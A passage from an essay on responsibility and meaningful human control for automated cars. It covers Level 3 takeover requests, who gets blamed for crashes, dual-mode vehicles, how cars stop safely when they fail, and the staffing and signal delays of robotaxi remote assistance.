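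Drawing conclusions from crashes alone is also a problem, because researchers who select cases in which a car hit something will find that the car did not respond to the reasons for avoiding the collision. Calvert and colleagues accept that a crash does not always indicate a loss of control, and that human drivers might not have prevented these three crashes.

### Counting what each level asks of a driver

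Evidence that Level 3 demands more than people can give would be a better-grounded reason for singling it out. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) looked for such evidence in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*. Their baseline was someone who had just passed a driving test in Europe. They took 128 skills, from checking tyre pressure to merging into traffic, from a European working group's list of what such a person must be able to do. They took 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and another 65 ways of dealing with unfamiliar situations, such as correcting a skid, from advanced driving courses. They estimated how many of these a driver needs at each level of automation.

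| What the driver needs | Level 0 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 128 | 114 | 43 to 114 | 0 to 40 |
| Rules | 254 | 250 | 66 to 250 | 29 to 51 |
| Ways of dealing with unfamiliar situations | 65 | 81 | 34 to 81 | 0 to unknown |

Level 2 adds 16 entries to the last row because supervising a machine is new work. For example, the driver has to keep track of how the driving is divided between her and the machine. The Level 3 figures are ranges because the skills she needs depend on the conditions in which the system can operate. If it works only in traffic jams, she needs as many skills as at Level 2, since she drives the rest of the trip. If it works almost everywhere, she may need only 43, mostly for tasks such as checking the oil before setting off.

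At Level 3, however, she is still the fallback. When the car hands over control, she may need all 128 skills, including up to 85 she has not been using. At Level 4 she may use even fewer skills, but nobody's safety depends on her quickly regaining the rest. Heikoop and colleagues conclude that Level 3 requires more of drivers than they "can intend, let alone perform". The later summary by Santoni de Sio and colleagues also puts the critical gap between supply and demand at Level 3.

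These numbers suggest where to look for a problem but do not measure its size. Heikoop and colleagues gave every skill the same weight, so checking the oil counts as much as emergency braking. They filled several cells by reasoning because research was lacking, and they did not test the framework on drivers. Their conclusion also depends on unused skills decaying, which is plausible over months, but someone who drives to the motorway by hand every morning will not forget how to merge while answering emails for an hour. By their own count, the driver of a car that automates only driving in traffic jams still needs 114 of the 128 skills. The mismatch is therefore largest for a Level 3 car that can drive itself nearly everywhere, and smallest for the limited systems that makers have sold.

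### Scoring the tracing condition

People can understand a system more or less well, so tracing is a matter of degree. Santoni de Sio and colleagues present a way of scoring it, called an evaluation cascade. An assessor gives each candidate a score from 0 to 5 on four aspects:

- A: how far the candidate has operational control, meaning the actual steering and braking
- B: how far a human is involved
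- C: how well the candidate understands the system and can use it
- D: how well the candidate understands their own moral responsibility for it.

For each aspect the assessor takes the highest score that any candidate achieved. If that is higher than the result for the aspect before, the assessor lowers it to match. The result for D is the final score. Writing *m* for the highest score on an aspect and *r* for the result after the cap, the steps are:

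- *r*(A) = *m*(A)
- *r*(B) = the lower of *r*(A) and *m*(B)
- *r*(C) = the lower of *r*(B) and *m*(C)
- *r*(D) = the lower of *r*(C) and *m*(D).

So the final score is the lowest of the four highest scores, and the order of the aspects affects only the intermediate results.

In the published example, a car with a manual and an automated mode scored 5, 4, 2 and 2, so its final score was 2 out of 5. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call this car "dual mode", apparently in the wide sense of the term. It lost points because people didn't understand the system or their own responsibility for it well enough. Relieving the driver of standby duty would not by itself improve their understanding of either.

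The next table applies the method to a Level 3 car at the moment of a takeover request. **All its scores are invented.** As in the published example, the automated system gets a score for operational control.

| Aspect | Automated system | Driver on standby | Chief engineer | Highest | After the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B: human involvement | – | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
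| C: understanding the system | – | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| D: understanding one's responsibility | – | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The car scores 4 out of 5, but the driver, who expects to take the blame, hardly understands the system, and the engineer, who understands it thoroughly, regards any crash as the driver's problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the same arrangement, between programmers and commanders, as an example of a responsibility gap. The cascade does not detect this gap because it takes the score for C from one person and the score for D from another, although tracing requires both in the same person. One repair would be to take the lower of C and D for each person, then use the highest result. The driver and the engineer would get 1 each, and the car's final score would fall from 4 to 1.

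Even a repaired score would not show why people acted as they did. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) discussed with five experts how to measure control over firefighting robots. They found scoring tracing useful but also recommended interviewing the operators afterwards about the reasons behind each outcome. After a failed handover, an investigator would want to know whether the driver misunderstood the message, mistrusted it or never heard it.

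### A duty that the driver cannot fulfil

The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin reached a similar conclusion about drivers without any theory of meaningful human control. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), they argue that a law could fairly hold users of self-driving cars liable for failing in a duty to watch the road and intervene only if users have a real chance to do so. In their view, blaming a death on the inattention of someone who could not have prevented it is a form of defamation, because the inattention did not cause the death.

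The principle behind this is that people do wrong by failing to act only if they could have acted. That is hard to dispute, but it applies to one crash at a time. An alert driver who gets ten seconds' notice of a simple lane closure usually has a real chance to intervene. A driver who gets two seconds while holding a laptop probably does not, and a driver who gets no request certainly has even less of a chance. The duty to intervene is therefore unfair in some Level 3 crashes and fair in others, so it does not follow that a driver on standby can never be to blame.

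In practice it may be hard to tell these cases apart. Experiments measure the average time that groups of people needed, but an investigator has to decide whether a particular driver could have taken over in time on a particular road. Without better evidence, the investigator may rely on the assumption that most people would have coped.

Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, in *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), argue that systems which rely on human supervision are likely to be dangerous in the hands of ordinary people. Their point is about safety, but it also bears on blame. If a maker can predict that a certain share of normal, careful users will fail at a task, the failure is little evidence about the character of whoever was at the wheel. Sparrow and Howard also argue that driving by hand should be illegal once driverless cars endanger other people less than human drivers do.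 Advocates of dual-mode vehicles should therefore be wary of citing them in support, since such a ban would rule out the manual mode.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of its cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves, and they stalled it. Much of the commentary afterwards focused on their mistakes.

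The Uber crash in Arizona partly fits the description. Prosecutors charged the test driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not Uber, which had disabled the emergency braking. Yet the driver had a duty to watch the road and was distracted, so the driver deserved some of the blame. Elish's phrase describes who tends to be blamed, but whether that person deserves it has to be judged in each case.

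### Whom people blame

Psychologists have tested this tendency by describing crashes to people and asking who was at fault. Niek Beckers and others did so in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), which looked at cars whose driver must take over at once when the automation fails. Participants blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

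Edmond Awad and others (2020) described to participants cases in which a car driven jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. A missed takeover request would often look like two mistakes, because the car could not cope and the driver did not respond. If people judge it the same way, drivers on standby can expect more than their share of the blame.

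Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) found that people judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it than when the person sharing the driving had, although other experiments have found that people blame the driver more. Their judgements evidently depend a great deal on how the crash is described, including who seems to have caused it and how many errors there were.

The study by Beckers and others is also about a driver who was supposed to be ready at every moment. Participants might be more lenient towards a driver whom the maker had told they could read. No survey can settle whether blame is fair, since a majority can be unfair. But these experiments do show that we cannot rely on the public to notice that a driver had no real chance and excuse them; Beckers's participants noticed this and still blamed the driver.

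### The driver's earlier choice

A drunk driver who hits someone may have been too impaired to brake in time, but nobody accepts that as an excuse. The driver was responsible earlier, when deciding to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this example to explain the origin of the idea of tracing, and it can also be used against the critics of Level 3. The commuter chose to switch the system on and open her laptop, so if she cannot cope when she has to take over again, she put herself in that position.

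They develop this idea with the example of airline pilots, who normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. Pilots also have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the aircraft's systems will allow them to do what they ought to do. A pilot who neglects this and later finds that the system prevents the right manoeuvre may be responsible for the collision, even though the pilot could do nothing by then.

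A driver on standby has comparable duties. She should know roughly what the system can handle, stay sober and awake, remain in her seat and be able to hear the alert. If she climbs into the back and the car crashes after an unanswered request, it is fair to blame her, even if she could not have reached the wheel in time. The objection succeeds to this extent, because a driver who carelessly gave up control is not excused by lacking it at the moment of the crash.

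But the drunk-driving example is persuasive mostly because the driver broke a rule that everybody knows. Reading at Level 3 breaks no rule, and being able to do it is the main reason to buy the car. Even trained pilots depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that when a pilot is not at fault, responsibility may pass to those people. An ordinary motorist knows far less about the machine than a pilot does and depends on others for more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty to make it reasonably easy for users to check what a system will let them do. The BMW's "ending soon" message does not help drivers much in checking this.

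If driving at Level 3 is no riskier than driving by hand, it is hard to see what a careful driver does wrong by choosing it. If it is riskier, the maker who sold the car and the authority that approved it were in a much better position to know. Someone might still hold her responsible simply for using a risky product. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose a way to respect both points. They argue that everyone who uses a self-driving car imposes a small risk on others, so all users should share the costs of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, and the person whose car happens to crash would carry no special guilt.

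Given this objection, the critics must give up the claim that a driver on standby never has the control that blame requires, but they can still argue that it is unfair to blame a driver who prepared properly, stayed available and had no real chance to prevent the crash.

### Someone at the manufacturer

By definition, tracing requires only one suitable person, who need not be in the car. Heikoop and colleagues reach this conclusion themselves. They suggest that designers, or possibly operators in a control room, are better candidates than drivers, who know less and do less as automation increases. An engineer who knows how often drivers fail to respond, and who accepts responsibility for what the car does when that happens, would satisfy the condition at Level 3. The car could then be under meaningful human control even if the driver did not have that control.

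This is a stronger objection to the case for skipping Level 3 than the one about earlier choices, because the claim about the driver could be true without being a reason to skip Level 3. If the problem is that the wrong person takes the blame, an obvious remedy is to keep Level 3 cars and assign responsibility to the right one.

The remedy has to make someone actually responsible, however. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* distinguishes this from nominal liability, where a rule names somebody as accountable. A company can pay every claim without employing anyone who both understands the handover and feels answerable for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing is meant to ensure that there are people able and motivated to prevent accidents, as well as to find a culprit after one. At a carmaker, that would mean people who study missed takeover requests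 and have the authority to change the design, or to withdraw the feature if they cannot make it safe enough. The makers whom Calvert and colleagues examined had the knowledge, but used disclaimers to pass the responsibility to drivers. Level 3 does not force makers to do this, but having a driver on standby makes it tempting.

Responsibility is hardest to assign just after the takeover. Before the commuter takes the wheel, the maker's system is driving, so we naturally hold the people who built it responsible for what happens. Half a minute after she takes over, she is an ordinary driver. In between, she has the controls without a reliable picture of the road, and the engineers no longer control the car. They are still responsible for how the handover went, including how much notice she had and whether the system kept helping for a few seconds, but not for every movement of her hands. The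 same interval occurs when someone takes over from a Level 4 system before a motorway exit, but that car can wait until she is ready, or stop if she never is. A Level 3 car may have to hand over to a person who is not ready, and in some of the crashes that follow, neither she nor the engineers will be clearly to blame.

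## How a dual-mode vehicle divides the driving

Santoni de Sio's 2016 white paper proposes a clean division of the driving that would avoid most of these muddled cases. The system drives on suitable, well-mapped motorways and acts as its own backup there, and a person drives everywhere else. He calls this "probably" the ideal way to keep a partly automated car under meaningful human control.

### Who is in control in each mode

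On his account, people control the car in both modes. When the driver steers, the car responds to her intentions. When the system drives, it responds to the reasons of the people who designed the car and planned the road, which satisfies the tracking condition.

In the automated mode, the person in the car chooses only the destination. In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control of the wheel and pedals. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use this scheme to warn against treating people as in control just because a car follows their general plans. A taxi passenger also picks the destination, but nobody holds the passenger responsible for the taxi's lane changes. Any control in the automated mode has to come from the designers and planners.

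Responsibility follows the same division, with the driver answering for her own mistakes and the designers of the car and the road system for theirs. Investigators therefore need to know who was driving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles, requires the system to record each time it is switched on or off, with the position and the time to within a second. Investigators can determine the mode from such a record much more easily than they can determine afterwards how much a driver on standby had understood.

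Responsibility is harder to assign when the machine is driving. If a road crew leaves old white lines visible and the car follows them into the cones, the maker can blame the road authority for the lines, and the authority can blame the maker for relying on them. Santoni de Sio assumes that somebody has properly designed and tested how the car and the road work together, and he does not say how to split the blame if nobody has. Still, both organisations had months to find the problem, while a driver on standby would have only seconds.

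### A gradual start or a skipped stage

The white paper's recommendations are more cautious than its ideal, which advocates of skipping Level 3 can cite. Santoni de Sio wants a gradual introduction that begins with partial automation and "supervised automation", his term for small driverless "pods" that a professional watches, possibly from a distant control room. The pods would at first run on their own tracks. He expected a human driver or supervisor to stay involved in some way for another 10 to 15 years.

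He also doubted that society could soon keep fully automated cars, like those Google was then testing, under meaningful human control. Such cars learn from data, so they would have to spend a very long time making mistakes on public roads. He compared this to putting medicines on the market by trial and error. Testers could never try every situation, and the cars would also have to handle people who bend the traffic rules and communicate by gesture. He cited Missy Cummings, who had told the US Senate that the automated cars of the time could not follow a police officer's directions.

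Some of this is out of date, since Waymo's taxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. But there was always a tension in the white paper, because a system that drives on a motorway without human backup must do by itself, on that road, much of what he thought full automation could not yet do safely. A motorway has no cyclists and few people waving their arms, but obstacles can still appear suddenly.

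The proposal makes most sense as advice to expand where the machine drives while the person's role stays the same. The machine would do all the driving on a few easy roads at first, and on more roads later. On this reading, carmakers could move gradually and still skip Level 3. Other readings are possible, because Santoni de Sio also counts Tesla's Autopilot as partial automation and does not tell carmakers to leave out cars with a driver on standby.

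Experience with aircraft supports introducing automation gradually, but does not show what the steps should be. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, attribute part of aviation's very low accident rate to automation that engineers developed with its users and introduced in small increments. Adding one more motorway to a system's operating conditions is also a small increment.

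### From switching on to handing back

Suppose the commuter has a dual-mode car whose automated mode works only on motorways. Before that mode can start, the system must check that it is within its operating conditions. The European rules require it to be able to recognise things including rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings, road type and location. It must also anticipate when it will leave its operating conditions. If any condition is not met, the mode stays off and she keeps driving.

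A careful designer would also have the car check whether the road ahead has somewhere to stop. Barbara Wendling gives the example of a failure on a bridge with no shoulder. A car should drive itself across such a bridge only if its backup systems could get it to the other side after a failure.

Once the automated mode is on, the commuter may sleep. The European Commission exempts fully automated vehicles from the systems that monitor whether a driver is available, but it requires a way for the people on board to stop the car. If she has to drive from the exit to her office, she must be fit to drive by the time she takes over, though not for the whole trip as a driver on standby must be. She therefore cannot spend the hour before the exit drinking alcohol.

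The transfer at her exit is planned. Seppelt and Victor (2016), in *Potential Solutions to Human Factors Challenges in Road Vehicle Automation*, distinguish planned transfers, such as those at the end of a suitable stretch of road, from unplanned ones, such as those after a malfunction. (Victor led research on the safety of automated cars at Volvo at the time.) Her exit is set as soon as she enters her destination, so the system can sound a first chime five minutes ahead, which at 130 km/h is almost 11 kilometres. That gives her time to wake up, find her shoes and look around. The system can keep driving until its cameras show that she has been watching the road for, say, 15 seconds, and then give her the wheel.

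The early notice should also help the driver drive better afterwards. Seppelt and Victor report that drivers in a simulator experiment by Merat and others took 10 seconds to steer steadily again after a predictable handover and 35 seconds after an unpredictable one.

If she sleeps through the chime, she will be late for work, but the system keeps driving. It might continue to the next rest area, or take the exit and park if its operating conditions extend that far. When it reaches the limit of those conditions, it must stop by itself. Under the European rules, makers should aim for braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

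European law restricts the handover more than this example does. It defines a dual-mode vehicle as one that may change modes, in either direction, only at a standstill. The commuter would have to pull into one service area to switch the system on and another to switch it off. That would remove the handover at speed and the dangerous half-minute after it, but add two stops to every trip. The regulation covers vehicles that drive themselves in a predefined area, on a fixed route or when parking, and a private car that can drive itself on any good motorway does not clearly fit any of these categories.

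### A takeover that can wait

In a dual-mode vehicle, a person still takes over from the machine at the end of most trips, but the takeover is optional, and someone who misses it loses only time. At Level 3, safety depends on the takeover, because the person must be in control before the car reaches something it cannot handle.

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first global regulation on automated driving, which sorts features by whether they need a person to take over. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer on the regulation, an ADSF-1 feature requires a "fallback user" who resumes control on request, while an ADSF-2 feature works without one. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for clarifying the regulation's text, points out that vehicles with human users may also have ADSF-2 features.

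The new rules also bring the two types closer together. AUTOCRYPT reports that the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state if the fallback user is missing or does not respond. Under SAE's proposal, features of both types must also aim to stop in a safe location once they have left their operating conditions. The remaining difference is that a Level 3 maker can expect most drivers to respond and treat the car's own stop as a backup, while the maker of a dual-mode vehicle has to assume that nobody will respond.

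### The roadworks again

If a map or a traffic service shows the closed lane, a dual-mode car that cannot drive through roadworks treats the closure as the end of the suitable road and sounds the chime several kilometres ahead. If the commuter does not wake up, the car leaves the motorway before the works or stops at a rest area.

In the original example, though, no map shows the roadworks. The car detects them at the first warning sign or muddled markings, perhaps a few hundred metres away. It can sound the chime but cannot count on a response, so it has to slow down and find somewhere to stop. The road crew may well have closed the shoulder too, in which case the car's only choice may be to stop in a live lane, just before the cones.

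A maker therefore cannot simply exclude roadworks from the operating conditions of a car that has nobody on standby. The system must handle anything that can appear on its roads without notice, at least for long enough to stop safely. The European Commission lists roadworks and lost cargo among the things a fully automated vehicle may have to detect and respond to. The white paper's ideal relies on good maps, but these do not show roadworks set up the same morning.

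The car must also recognise that it should not enter the roadworks. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* in June that Waymo had taken its robotaxis off freeways because they had been entering construction zones. A private dual-mode car with the same weakness would drive into the roadworks while its owner slept.

### Parking garages, assisted driving and folding wheels

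Carmakers can already produce one kind of dual-mode vehicle in large numbers, for use in car parks. In automated valet parking, the driver can get out near the entrance and the car drives itself to a space. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits the automated mode to 30 km/h and normally allows switching between modes only in parking spaces or designated transition areas. When the car returns, it stops, stays still and sets its controls for manual driving, and the driver takes over with no continuous assistance running. Europe has capped registrations of each type of fully automated vehicle at 1,500 a year, and parking is the first use for which the Commission has lifted the cap.

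Seppelt and Victor propose a different pair of modes. In "shared" or supervised driving, at Levels 1 and 2, the automation helps but the driver is responsible throughout. (In the white paper, "supervised" refers to the pods with a professional watching.) In "delegated" or unsupervised driving, at Levels 4 and 5, nobody expects the person to be the fallback. Carmakers would stay at Level 2 until they could build Level 4.

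This plan skips Level 3 but still has the driver and the car share tasks, which Santoni de Sio objects to. In its defence, Seppelt and Victor cite a field trial in which drivers with adaptive cruise control and collision warnings braked harshly less often and followed other cars less closely, even though they looked away from the road more. The trial is weak evidence for Level 2, because adaptive cruise control is a Level 1 feature and its users still have to steer. Seppelt and Victor also report simulator studies in which drivers looked away from the road much more when the steering was automated than when the speed was. They present their plan as one of two options, the other being to make Level 3 as good as possible, and they concede that carmakers may have to pass through Level 3 anyway.

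Tensor, a Silicon Valley company, has designed a car for private owners. Its steering wheel folds away and its pedals retract, according to Automotive Dive. Where Level 4 driving is not available, the owner drives by hand or switches to an "assisted driving" mode. Tensor (2026) calls this a "dual-mode strategy". Yet Just Auto reports that the company also advertises support for all levels from 0 to 4, including the Level 3 mode that dual-mode vehicles are supposed to make unnecessary.

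Just Auto gave the second half of 2026 as the expected delivery date. An August 2026 article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Tensor показала личный автомобиль с автопилотом четвёртого уровня* (Darth Sahara, 2026), still described deliveries as due that year. Tesla has gone further with its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel. Walford (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab Debut* that the company formally introduced it into its own ride-hailing fleet in September 2026. This design leaves no confusion about who is driving, but passengers cannot drive the car out of the area where the system works.

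### Drivers who mistake the mode

A driver has fewer ways to be wrong about which mode the car is in when it has two modes instead of three, but a mistake can be worse. Someone who wrongly believes that a Level 4 mode is on may go to sleep, whereas with a Level 3 mode she might read a message on her phone.

The danger of mistaking one mode for the other is greatest in Seppelt and Victor's scheme, because the car steers itself in both its Level 2 and Level 4 modes, and the two can feel identical to the driver. If the only mode besides the automated one is fully manual, the car begins to drift in that mode as soon as nobody steers, and a driver who is awake will probably notice. A folding steering wheel makes the mistake even less likely, because a person with no wheel in front of her can see that she isn't driving.

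It is less clear what the car should switch to when the automated mode ends. In the Gothenburg experiment by Kim and colleagues, two drivers expected to return to Level 2 assistance but found themselves driving entirely by hand. The European parking rules prevent this misunderstanding by requiring the car to always hand back control without continuous assistance. That works well at a standstill, but at 130 km/h it would remove steering assistance in the half-minute when drivers need it most, so designers of motorway cars have to weigh clarity against support. In May 2026 the United Nations working group still had transitions from automated to assisted driving on its list of work, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

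Instructions can help a little. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* welcomes the requirement that makers explain their systems clearly to users, and promises that the federation's motoring clubs will teach drivers about them. It also warns that a car's technical ability to drive itself does not ensure that an ordinary person can operate it safely.

### Passengers who grab the wheel

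A passenger who wakes up to see a lorry very close on her left may seize the wheel, even though the car was handling the situation safely. Santoni de Sio calls this kind of error "underdelegation", taking control when it would be safer to leave it with the machine. The designer of a Level 3 car has to make it easy for the driver to take over, because the car depends on it, but the designer of a dual-mode vehicle can choose whether to do so.

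One option is for the car to ignore a passenger who grabs the wheel. If the modes can change only at a standstill, grabbing it does not make her the driver, and she has to ask the car to stop instead. In the European test for automated parking, someone inside the car interferes with the controls, and the driving must then continue according to the maker's declared strategy. The white paper argues that forcing a driver to give up control would violate her freedom, though the system may nudge her to do so. But letting her refuse to hand over the driving is different from letting her take it back while half asleep at motorway speed.

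The opposite danger is a machine that nobody can override in time. Two Boeing Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In their 2024 chapter, Calvert and colleagues name faulty sensors in a new automatic control system as one cause. The pilots did not know the system was on board and did not manage to intervene. A passenger who sees an obstacle her car has failed to detect, but finds that the steering wheel does not respond, would be in a similar position.

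As a compromise, the car could accept an override only after a deliberate action, such as holding the wheel with both hands while looking at the road for two seconds. This would filter out most startled grabs, but it would also delay a passenger who was right to intervene. Whether it would save lives depends on how often passengers are right when the car is wrong, and too few people have used private dual-mode vehicles for anyone to know.

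### Drivers who get out of practice

People who let a machine do a task gradually become worse at it. Seppelt and Victor cite Onnasch and colleagues, who analyzed 18 studies and found that more automation improved routine performance but left operators less aware of the situation and less able to recover when something went wrong. The studies came from aviation, process control and similar work, and none concerned cars.

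A dual-mode vehicle divides the practice unevenly, because the machine drives the monotonous motorway and the person drives in towns and on country lanes. If the commuter drives by hand for ten minutes at each end of two daily trips, 220 days a year, she still gets almost 150 hours of practice a year, and she will not forget how to turn across traffic. But if the automated mode will not start one snowy morning, she has to drive the whole motorway herself in some of the year's worst conditions, and she may not have merged into fast traffic for months.

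She has one advantage over a driver on standby, who must take over within a few seconds. She can drive slowly, leave later or stay at home. However, she has to cope for an hour.

If the system improves until it can handle everything except snow, its owner may drive by hand on only a few days each year. Regular manual practice is the obvious way to maintain her skills, and Santoni de Sio suggests new forms of training and licensing. A car could prompt its owner to drive the motorway herself once a week in good weather. Many owners would ignore the prompt, because they bought the car to avoid that drive. If the machine is the safer driver, the practice also adds a small risk.

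### What the backup costs and how good it must be

If a car's steering motor fails, an alert driver can still turn the wheel by hand. A car whose owner is asleep needs backups for steering, braking, sensing the road and powering its computers. Seppelt and Victor expect designers who cannot use the driver as a fallback to add such backups and to meet stricter levels of ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in cars. The European rules require the system to diagnose its own faults and, when stopping the car, to allow for whatever steering and braking still work. Darth Sahara counts 37 cameras, 5 laser scanners and 11 radars on Tensor's car, and New Atlas describes three layers of safety in the car's computing, with backup chips.

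Backup equipment is harder to justify in a private car than in a taxi. Suppose it adds $10,000 to the price of a car that lasts five years. If the automated mode runs for one hour a day, the equipment costs about $5.50 per hour of use. In a taxi that works twelve hours a day, it costs 46 cents. The amounts are invented, but they show why a company might start with taxis. The extra cost compared with a Level 3 car is smaller, because a Level 3 car must also keep driving for several seconds after a takeover request and, under the new United Nations rules, stop itself if nobody responds.

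The backup also has to be much better than the emergency stop of a Level 3 car, because it replaces the person as well. Suppose a system unexpectedly reaches a limit. Let *p* be the chance that a driver on standby fails to take over in time, *b* the chance that a timely takeover ends in a crash, and *q* the chance that the car's own stop ends in a crash. The risk at Level 3 is then

(1 − *p*) × *b* + *p* × *q*.

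With invented values of 5 per cent for *p*, 0.2 per cent for *b* and 20 per cent for *q*, the Level 3 car crashes in about 1.2 per cent of the cases where it reaches a limit. A dual-mode vehicle with the same emergency stop and a sleeping owner would crash in 20 per cent, so its stop would have to be about 17 times as reliable to match the Level 3 car. If drivers on standby failed 30 per cent of the time instead of 5, the Level 3 risk would rise to about 6.1 per cent, and the dual-mode vehicle's stop would have to be only a little more than three times as reliable.

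Something similar may happen at sea. Calvert and colleagues describe a review of 100 shipping accidents by Wróbel and others (2017), who judged that autonomous ships would have run aground less often, but that groundings and fires would have had worse consequences with nobody on board to deal with them. Even an unreliable human backup has some value, and a maker who removes it has to replace it with engineering. The amount of engineering needed depends on how often drivers on standby fail, which nobody yet knows.

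## What the car does when it cannot go on and no driver is on standby

Most experience with cars that must handle their own failures comes from driverless taxis. Waymo's taxis need the same kind of fallback as dual-mode vehicles, even though their passengers never take the wheel.

### From the fault to the stop

If one of the car's computers fails on a motorway while the owner is asleep, the system first has to detect the fault. That is easy when a part stops sending data. But a slightly misaligned camera still sends plausible pictures, and the system can detect the error only by comparing them with data from its other sensors.

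Next the system switches to its backup parts, and what still works determines how far the car can go. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) divides the possible stops into two groups. The car leaves the lane and parks if the system can still steer, brake, accelerate and detect obstacles well enough, and otherwise stops in its path. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition of the standard, gives an example of the better outcome, in which a driverless car in a city centre turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for help.

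A car with working backups may also drive on for a while, perhaps slowly, to reach a better place. Let *r* be the chance of a crash per kilometre with the fault, *d* the distance to the better place, *t* the chance that a stop there ends in a crash, and *s* the same chance for a stop in the lane. Driving on is safer if

*r* × *d* + *t* < *s*.

If *s* is 2 per cent, *t* is 0.2 per cent and *r* is 0.05 per cent (all invented values), the car should drive up to 36 kilometres to avoid stopping in its lane. If it has lost its forward sensors and *r* rises to 1 per cent, the limit falls to 1.8 kilometres.

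Often the car cannot go on because the system cannot determine what to do, even though nothing has broken. It may have reached a traffic light that is out or a road closure it cannot interpret. The car could still drive if someone told it what to do, so companies employ people to give that guidance.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers have mostly designed automated cars to be safe by avoiding collisions and by slowing or stopping when the system is unsure. Stopping keeps the car from hitting anyone, but other road users can still run into it or need the space it occupies.

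When a car stops on a motorway, the main danger is the traffic behind it. A driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 163 metres to stop from 130 km/h, but only 37 metres from 50 km/h. A car also has almost seven times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed. Getting out may be as dangerous for the occupants as staying in. Many motorways have a shoulder, though, and reaching it removes much of the risk.

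When the car stops in a city street, drivers behind will usually stop in time or steer around it. But parked cars may leave it nowhere to pull over, and if it stops in a junction it can block traffic from every direction. This may delay an ambulance and harm a patient several streets away. Crash statistics would not include that patient, so they understate the harm from bad stops in cities.

### What the remote worker sees and decides

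In early 2026, seven American companies described their remote assistance in letters to Senator Edward Markey. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, wrote that its staff can only give information and advice, and that a lorry should remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

According to the letters, workers at Zoox, a robotaxi company, can see and hear what the system detects and see what it plans to do, while those at Motional have access to the outside cameras and sensors but cannot see the cabin. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops, sends its proposed plan and waits. The worker can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The system then checks the road again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it detects no danger.

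Waymo's workers often answer multiple-choice questions. The Autopian's *A Lot Of The Reactions To Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention* quotes a company post saying that workers can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. A worker joins when a car requests help, answers within seconds and returns to a common pool. Workers do not watch the cars for signs of trouble.

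Remote driving is more sensitive to signal delays because they affect the steering. Tesla allows it as a last resort. According to its letter, workers may take over a car that is stopped or moving at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h), and then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that would let a specially trained worker prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

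### How many workers, and how long they take

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. About half were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Only workers in the United States handle collisions and other emergencies.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the investigation by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies had refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo argued that the raw number would mislead because its system resolves the vast majority of requests before a worker answers. Motional instead disclosed that the share of its remote sessions concerning unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent in 2022 to about 6 per cent by 2026. This shows what the cars had learned to handle, but not how many remote sessions there were in total.

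Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour a worker was on duty. If each answer took half a minute and the workers never paused, they could have helped about once every three miles. The true rate is presumably much lower, but no one can conclude from the staffing figures alone that the cars seldom needed people.

The companies were more open about the delay in the signal. Waymo reported a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility reported 100 to 140, with a worst case of 500, and Nuro reported 200. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats these differences as a serious risk. They would be one if the workers were driving the cars remotely, but a quarter of a second hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for an answer. The wait for a free worker matters far more. Waymo says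 that an exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but as with takeover times, the average is uninformative because the trouble comes from the rare long waits.

### The San Francisco power outage

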